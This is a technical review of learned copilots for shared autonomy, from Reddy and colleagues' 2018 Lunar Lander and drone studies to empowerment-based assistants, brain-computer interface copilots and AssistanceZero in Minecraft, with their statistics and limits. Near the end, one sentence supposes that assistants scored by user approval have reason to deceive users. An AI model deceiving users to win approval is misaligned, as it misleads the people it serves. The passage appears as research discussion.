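Three men and one woman, with an average age of 23, took part. Each had two practice flights, then flew 20 times alone and 20 times with the copilot, again with the order balanced. The motion-capture system checked whether the drone was on the pad, and an experimenter pressed a button to report whether the camera faced the right object, so the final reward did not come from the pilot. A "crash" in this study meant landing off the pad or flying out of bounds, which included gentle landings in the wrong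 place.

In the drone study, the researchers set α to 1 while the pilot was pressing keys, so the copilot obeyed every command. When the pilot let go, they set α to 0 and the copilot flew the drone. This is closer to an autopilot that switches on by itself than to a copilot that corrects mistakes, so the study did not test the part of the method that weighs a pilot's command against better actions.

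When flying alone, the pilots gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With the copilot, they first turned the drone to face the target, then mostly let the copilot fly it to the pad. The copilot had no memory, but it could cope when the pilot stopped giving commands because the drone's heading still showed which way the pilot wanted to face. The copilot only had to avoid turning away from that heading.

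All four participants rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot's help. Successes rose (F(1, 3) = 44.1) and crashes fell (F(1, 3) = 62.3), with p < 0.01 for both. As in the game, the teams both succeeded and crashed more often than the solo copilot. In the dissertation, Reddy calls the evidence "mainly anecdotal" because there were so few participants, and in the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Reddy and colleagues describe the drone work as a pilot, or preliminary, study.

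The four pilots' answers fit this division of labour. All strongly agreed that the copilot helped them land on the pad and that they understood what it was trying to do. None agreed that it helped them point the camera. Three preferred flying with it, but the fourth strongly disagreed. Handing over control by releasing the keys may be easier to understand than a machine sometimes altering a command, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to test this.

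### Modelling the pilot's mistaken beliefs

The copilot learned to help without a model of why people fly badly. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used such a model for the same game, assuming that people choose sensible actions based on a mistaken idea of its physics. A system that can infer how a pilot thinks the physics works can also infer what the pilot expected each command to do, and then make that happen.

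The method has two stages. The first looks for the beliefs that best explain how people fly towards known goals. It assumes that a pilot chooses actions with probabilities

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ over a′ of exp Q(s, a′),

where the Q-values are calculated with the physics the pilot believes in. Actions that seem better to the pilot are more likely, and the algorithm adjusts the believed physics until the observed commands become as probable as possible. A single landing site would not be enough. Any behaviour would then make sense for a pilot who believed that every action leads straight to that site. The researchers therefore used nine sites, with five flights to each from every participant.

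In the second stage, the system no longer needs to know the goal. When the pilot gives a command aᴴ in state s, it executes the action

a = argmin over a′ of D_KL( T_believed(· | s, aᴴ) ‖ T_real(· | s, a′) ).

T_believed gives the next states the pilot expects, T_real gives the ones that would actually follow, and D_KL measures how far apart the two predictions are. Suppose a lander is falling at 3 metres per second and the pilot leaves the engine off, expecting the speed to rise to 3.1. In reality it would rise to 3.5 with the engine off and stay at 3.0 with it on. The system fires the engine, because that comes closer to what the pilot expected. (The numbers are invented.)

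Twelve people, nine men and three women, flew 45 times with this assistance and 45 times without it, in balanced order. The game kept its default physics, without the sturdier legs. The model that best explained their flying was of a game that ran more slowly than the real one, with weaker forces. Assistance based on this model raised successes (F(1, 11) = 109.6) and reduced crashes (F(1, 11) = 126.3), with p < 0.0001 for both. It also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and the rate of switching between actions rose from 18 to 84 a minute.

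People felt more in control with this help, even though the system was changing their commands. Their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. The copilot's players were not asked this question, so we can't tell from their complaints about control which method feels better.

The studies also cannot show which method works better, because they used different versions of the game, different amounts of practice and different numbers of flights, and nobody compared the two methods directly. The larger F-values in the copilot study do not show that it works better, since F depends on how much people vary as well as on how much they improve. The methods also need different information. The belief model requires the real physics and a set of flights with known goals, but no reward once it starts helping. The copilot does not need the physics, but has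 to learn from the outcomes of many flights.

The belief study suggests that people share some of their systematic mistakes, which matters for the copilot's design. Reddy and colleagues based each participant's assistance on a model built from earlier participants' flights, then compared that model with one built only from the participant's own flights. The two models agreed. If most players err in the same direction, a copilot could provide much of its help without adapting to each person. However, the check was coarse because the models chose among only 100 random settings of the game's physics, and the speed of the game mattered far more than anything else. Smaller personal differences could have gone unnoticed.

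Successful help also doesn't prove that people held the mistaken belief. A player who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also fly as though the game were slower and benefit from a gentler craft. Reddy and colleagues similarly allow that people may know how the lander moves but rely on a simpler picture because they can't plan quickly enough with what they know. We can't tell from the flights alone which explanation is right. The distinction matters less for the copilot, because it only has to learn which actions lead to a good landing after a given command.

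## Since 2018: new copilots and larger assistance games

Although Dragan worked on both the copilot and the assistance game, the 2018 paper neither uses the term "assistance game" nor cites the 2016 paper that defined it. Rohin Shah (2018) placed the copilot within alignment research by listing the paper in *The Alignment Newsletter #3* under reward learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want. Shah's entry, dated 23 April, noted that the copilot continues to need the person, whereas in most reward learning the person can leave once the system performs well.

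In both shared autonomy and assistance games, one party knows the goal, and the two parties succeed or fail together. If the pilot always behaves the same way, each setting becomes a POMDP with a hidden goal. But the copilot treats the pilot as part of the environment, so its training does not optimize the two strategies jointly. An ideal assistant in an assistance game also updates its belief about the goal after every action, whereas the main version of the copilot has no explicit belief and no memory to store one.

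Another, partial difference is that the copilot needs somebody to report after each training flight whether it succeeded, while the assistant in an assistance game must act on the history of states and actions without observing its score. The copilot doesn't observe its score during a flight either, and researchers who train assistants for large games also need the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained it by training with simulated people whose goals the training program had access to.

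The two kinds of assistant also defer for different reasons. In the game, the assistant has reason to follow the person while their actions reveal something new about the reward. That reason weakens as the assistant becomes sure of the goal, even if the assistant is wrong. The copilot defers because its designers set a tolerance, α, which stays the same whether the goal is obvious or unclear. The copilot therefore does not become more cautious when it is unsure, but the pilot keeps some control when the copilot is confidently mistaken.

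### Finer corrections and faster copilots

The 2018 copilot was hard to use with continuous controls such as joysticks. In 2020 Charles Schaff and Matthew Walter avoided this problem with a residual policy, a network that outputs a correction to the pilot's command. In the form that Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, later used, the robot executes

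a = aᴴ + c · Δ,

where aᴴ is the pilot's command, Δ is the correction and c limits its size. (Rotations combine by a slightly different rule.) The pilot's command is always the starting point, so the copilot no longer needs a separate test of which actions are similar to it. Schaff and Walter also trained with simulated pilots that imitated recorded human behaviour, although they did most of their testing in simulation.

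In 2023 Takuma Yoneda and colleagues replaced the reward with demonstrations. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic examples by removing noise in small steps, on expert actions. Training doesn't require a list of goals or a pilot. The copilot adds noise to the pilot's command and then removes it, which moves the command towards something an expert might do in that state. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of what the pilot intended, so choosing the amount of noise is much like choosing α.

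Removing noise step by step is slow. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to do it in a single pass. In Lunar Lander, the earlier method needed up to 24 passes through its network and took 10 to 19 milliseconds per action, nearly a whole frame of the game at worst. The new one took about 1 to 2 milliseconds. With a simulated pilot that often repeated its last action, success rose from 40% without help to 76% with the older method and 88% with the new one. But the older method did better with a pilot whose every command was too weak (93% against 80%). The landing pad stayed in one place, so these tests did not include the hidden-goal problem from the 2018 work.

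Sun and colleagues then asked ten people to insert pegs with a real robot arm while watching through a side camera. Successes rose from 40 to 50 out of 60 attempts, and the average time fell from 28.4 to 24.1 seconds.

Sha and colleagues object that methods like these need a competent expert to imitate, and that if a machine can already do the task, controlling it by hand is often no longer the problem. This is a good objection when everyone knows the goal, but it is weaker when the goal is hidden from the machine, because a machine that can land on any pad still needs a person to choose one.

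Their own copilot learns in simulation from less than five minutes of recorded human control per task. A simulated pilot picks a recorded command close to its current one and replays a short stretch of what followed, with some random disturbance. This method is crude, but it keeps the pilot close to what people really did. The copilot practises with this pilot and then helps real people without further training. Its reward has the same two parts as in 2018.

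Sixteen male students tried the copilot on a real robot arm. Twelve novices meshed gears or inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. Novices succeeded more often with the copilot. In nut threading, success improved by up to 30%, but each operator made only five attempts with each method. The participants always knew when the copilot was on, which may have influenced their favourable ratings of it.

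In simulation, Sha and colleagues also tested the copilot with pilots it had not trained with, including versions of the slow and error-prone pilots from 2018. They scored progress through each task from 0 to 1. In nut threading, the copilot raised the error-prone pilot's score from 0.24 to 0.69 and a near-optimal pilot's from 0.61 to 0.74, but in peg insertion it lowered the near-optimal pilot's score from 0.99 to 0.93. A copilot trained with a neural network that imitated the human data made almost no progress in nut threading with any pilot. The choice of training pilot can therefore matter a great deal, even if a copilot doesn't need to train with the person it will help.

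Sha and colleagues also used the copilot to collect training data for a robot that works alone. After learning from assisted demonstrations of gear meshing, the robot inserted the gear 11 times out of 20, compared with 1 out of 20 after learning from the same number of unassisted attempts. The person whom Shah called necessary can eventually become unnecessary here because the gear always goes in the same place. Each of these tasks has one correct outcome, and the copilot helps more by adding precision than by working out what the person wants.

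### Commands from brain signals

In the dissertation, Reddy called brain–computer interfaces the most promising use for this kind of assistance. These interfaces turn brain activity into commands, which are especially unreliable when the sensors sit outside the skull. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pairs such an interface with two copilots. One helps steer a cursor and was trained with reinforcement learning on simulated brain commands. The other helps control a robot arm and follows a simple written rule instead. It picks up a block when the arm comes near one and puts it down when the arm comes near a marked cross. A camera finds the blocks and crosses.

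Three people without impairments and one man with paralysed legs used the system. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites published results in which the cursor copilot made the unimpaired participants 2.1 times as fast at reaching targets and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. Without the copilot, he could not complete the arm task, which was to move four blocks to four chosen places. With it, he took about six and a half minutes, according to *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), an announcement by the researchers' engineering school, UCLA Samueli.

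The review gives his success rate on that task as 93%. This probably means 26 of 28 blocks, since he made seven attempts with four blocks each. He could also correct mistakes. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), includes a stricter test in which each trial ended as soon as he put a block down anywhere. He succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and none of 32 without it. The copilot helped, but the 93% figure makes his control sound more reliable than it was.

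The supplement also reports that two other people with paralysed legs tried the system for a day, but the researchers could not decode their attempted leg movements well and did not continue testing with them. A copilot can do little for a person whose commands carry almost no information. Lee and colleagues also assume a short list of possible goals, such as nine cursor positions or four blocks. For tasks without such a list, such as free drawing, their system falls back to the ordinary interface without a copilot.

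### Giving people more influence instead of guessing

Another line of work questions whether an assistant should try to work out the goal at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed increasing a person's *empowerment*, meaning how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. Dragan was a co-author of this work too. For a state s, empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_T | s),

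where A is a sequence of T actions, p(A) is a probability distribution over such sequences, and S_T is the state they lead to. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions tells an observer about the outcome. If every action has a certain effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. With 8 reachable states it is 3 bits, and opening a door that doubles the number to 16 raises it to 4. The assistant can open the door without knowing where the person wants to go.

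Du and colleagues first tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre. When the assistant knew the goal was one of two squares, inferring the goal succeeded every time and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the assistant's list of possible goals, and to 50% when the list included every square. In the failures, the assistant had pushed a block onto the goal, and the person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. Maximizing empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

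They then added an empowerment bonus to the 2018 copilot's reward in Lunar Lander. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one that lacked the bonus. Their average success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001).

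Both copilots still received a reward for landing at the right site and a record of the pilot's last 20 commands, so this result does not show that people are better off when the copilot ignores their goals. The bonus added to the general part of the 2018 reward and mainly made the craft steadier and slower. It also required a simulator to produce the random flights. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the pilot from landing.

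*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes how to estimate a related quantity in larger environments. One learned representation predicts future states from the current state and the actions of both the human and the assistant, while another leaves out the human's action. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the human's action improves the prediction. The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, where it helped a program that imitated human players. The scores below are average rewards in three kitchens.

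| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline. It did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The experiments also involved no real people.

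The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, increasing a person's empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for their average reward. One condition, which real goals don't meet, is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The paper acknowledges that people often want things that reduce their options. For example, a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children. Landing also reduces options, because a craft on the ground can reach fewer places than one in the air. That may be why Du and colleagues' lander hovered when the empowerment bonus was too large.

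### A planner that predicts the goal

Goal inference looks far more capable in an assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues built in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person starts building a house from a plan, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

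The first attempt used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common model-free method, with a simulated human builder. PPO could easily build a house when given the plan, but when the plan was hidden, the assistant built about 0% of the house. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward was also noisy because it depended partly on the human's actions. Removing the network's memory raised the assistant's share to 2.2%. Further changes, including a direct incentive to place correct blocks, raised it to 7.2%.

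Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. Its network estimates how likely each type of block is at each place in the finished house, and what the human will do next. A planner uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose among them. This assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 building actions instead of 200. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the planner after training and let the network choose actions directly, so extra computation during the game does not explain its advantage.

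For the test with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with a more realistic simulated builder, based partly on recordings of five people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than when they worked alone. Several liked that when a person broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant learned from the correction and removed others like them. Du and colleagues' trapped person had no such way to correct a mistake, which may be one reason goal inference failed there even with far fewer possible goals. Houses also resemble one another, so a network can learn what usually goes together without considering every possible plan.

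PPO's failure in Minecraft does not undermine the 2018 results, because the 2018 copilot used a different model-free algorithm and its pilots had much simpler goals, each a single place or direction. Nearly every command could give some information about the pilot's goal, and part of the reward did not depend on that goal. PPO also worked for Sha and colleagues' robot arm and for the brain-controlled cursor, where there were few possible goals or only one. The Minecraft result does cast doubt on whether a network could learn to help with goals made of many parts from only a person's actions and a reward.

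AssistanceZero is closer to the 2018 variant in which a second network predicted the landing site. That network gave the copilot only its best guess, while AssistanceZero keeps probabilities for the whole house. Both need training examples with known goals, but the Minecraft assistant could help with houses it had never seen, so its designers did not have to list the exact goal in advance.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, as future work, training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would benefit from asking questions when the task was unclear. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because the user's approval would not determine its score.

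None of these experiments guarantees that a person and an assistant who are both still learning will end up working well together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a simplified game. In each round, the human sees the state of the world, while the assistant sees only the human's actions. The proof compares their total reward with that of the best pair of policies they could have chosen in hindsight.

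The researchers give efficient learning algorithms for both players that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best total. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this level grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), and halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a string of random numbers, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/T^(1/2), and four times as many rounds are enough to halve it. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

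In 2018, Reddy and colleagues left open whether a copilot's learning converges when its user also adapts. The new theorem only partly answers this question. It allows the assistant to use any of a broad class of learning methods but requires the human to follow a particular algorithm, and real pilots adapt in their own ways. The benchmark policies also choose one pair of actions for each hidden state, whereas in a flight every command changes what the pilot and copilot can do next.
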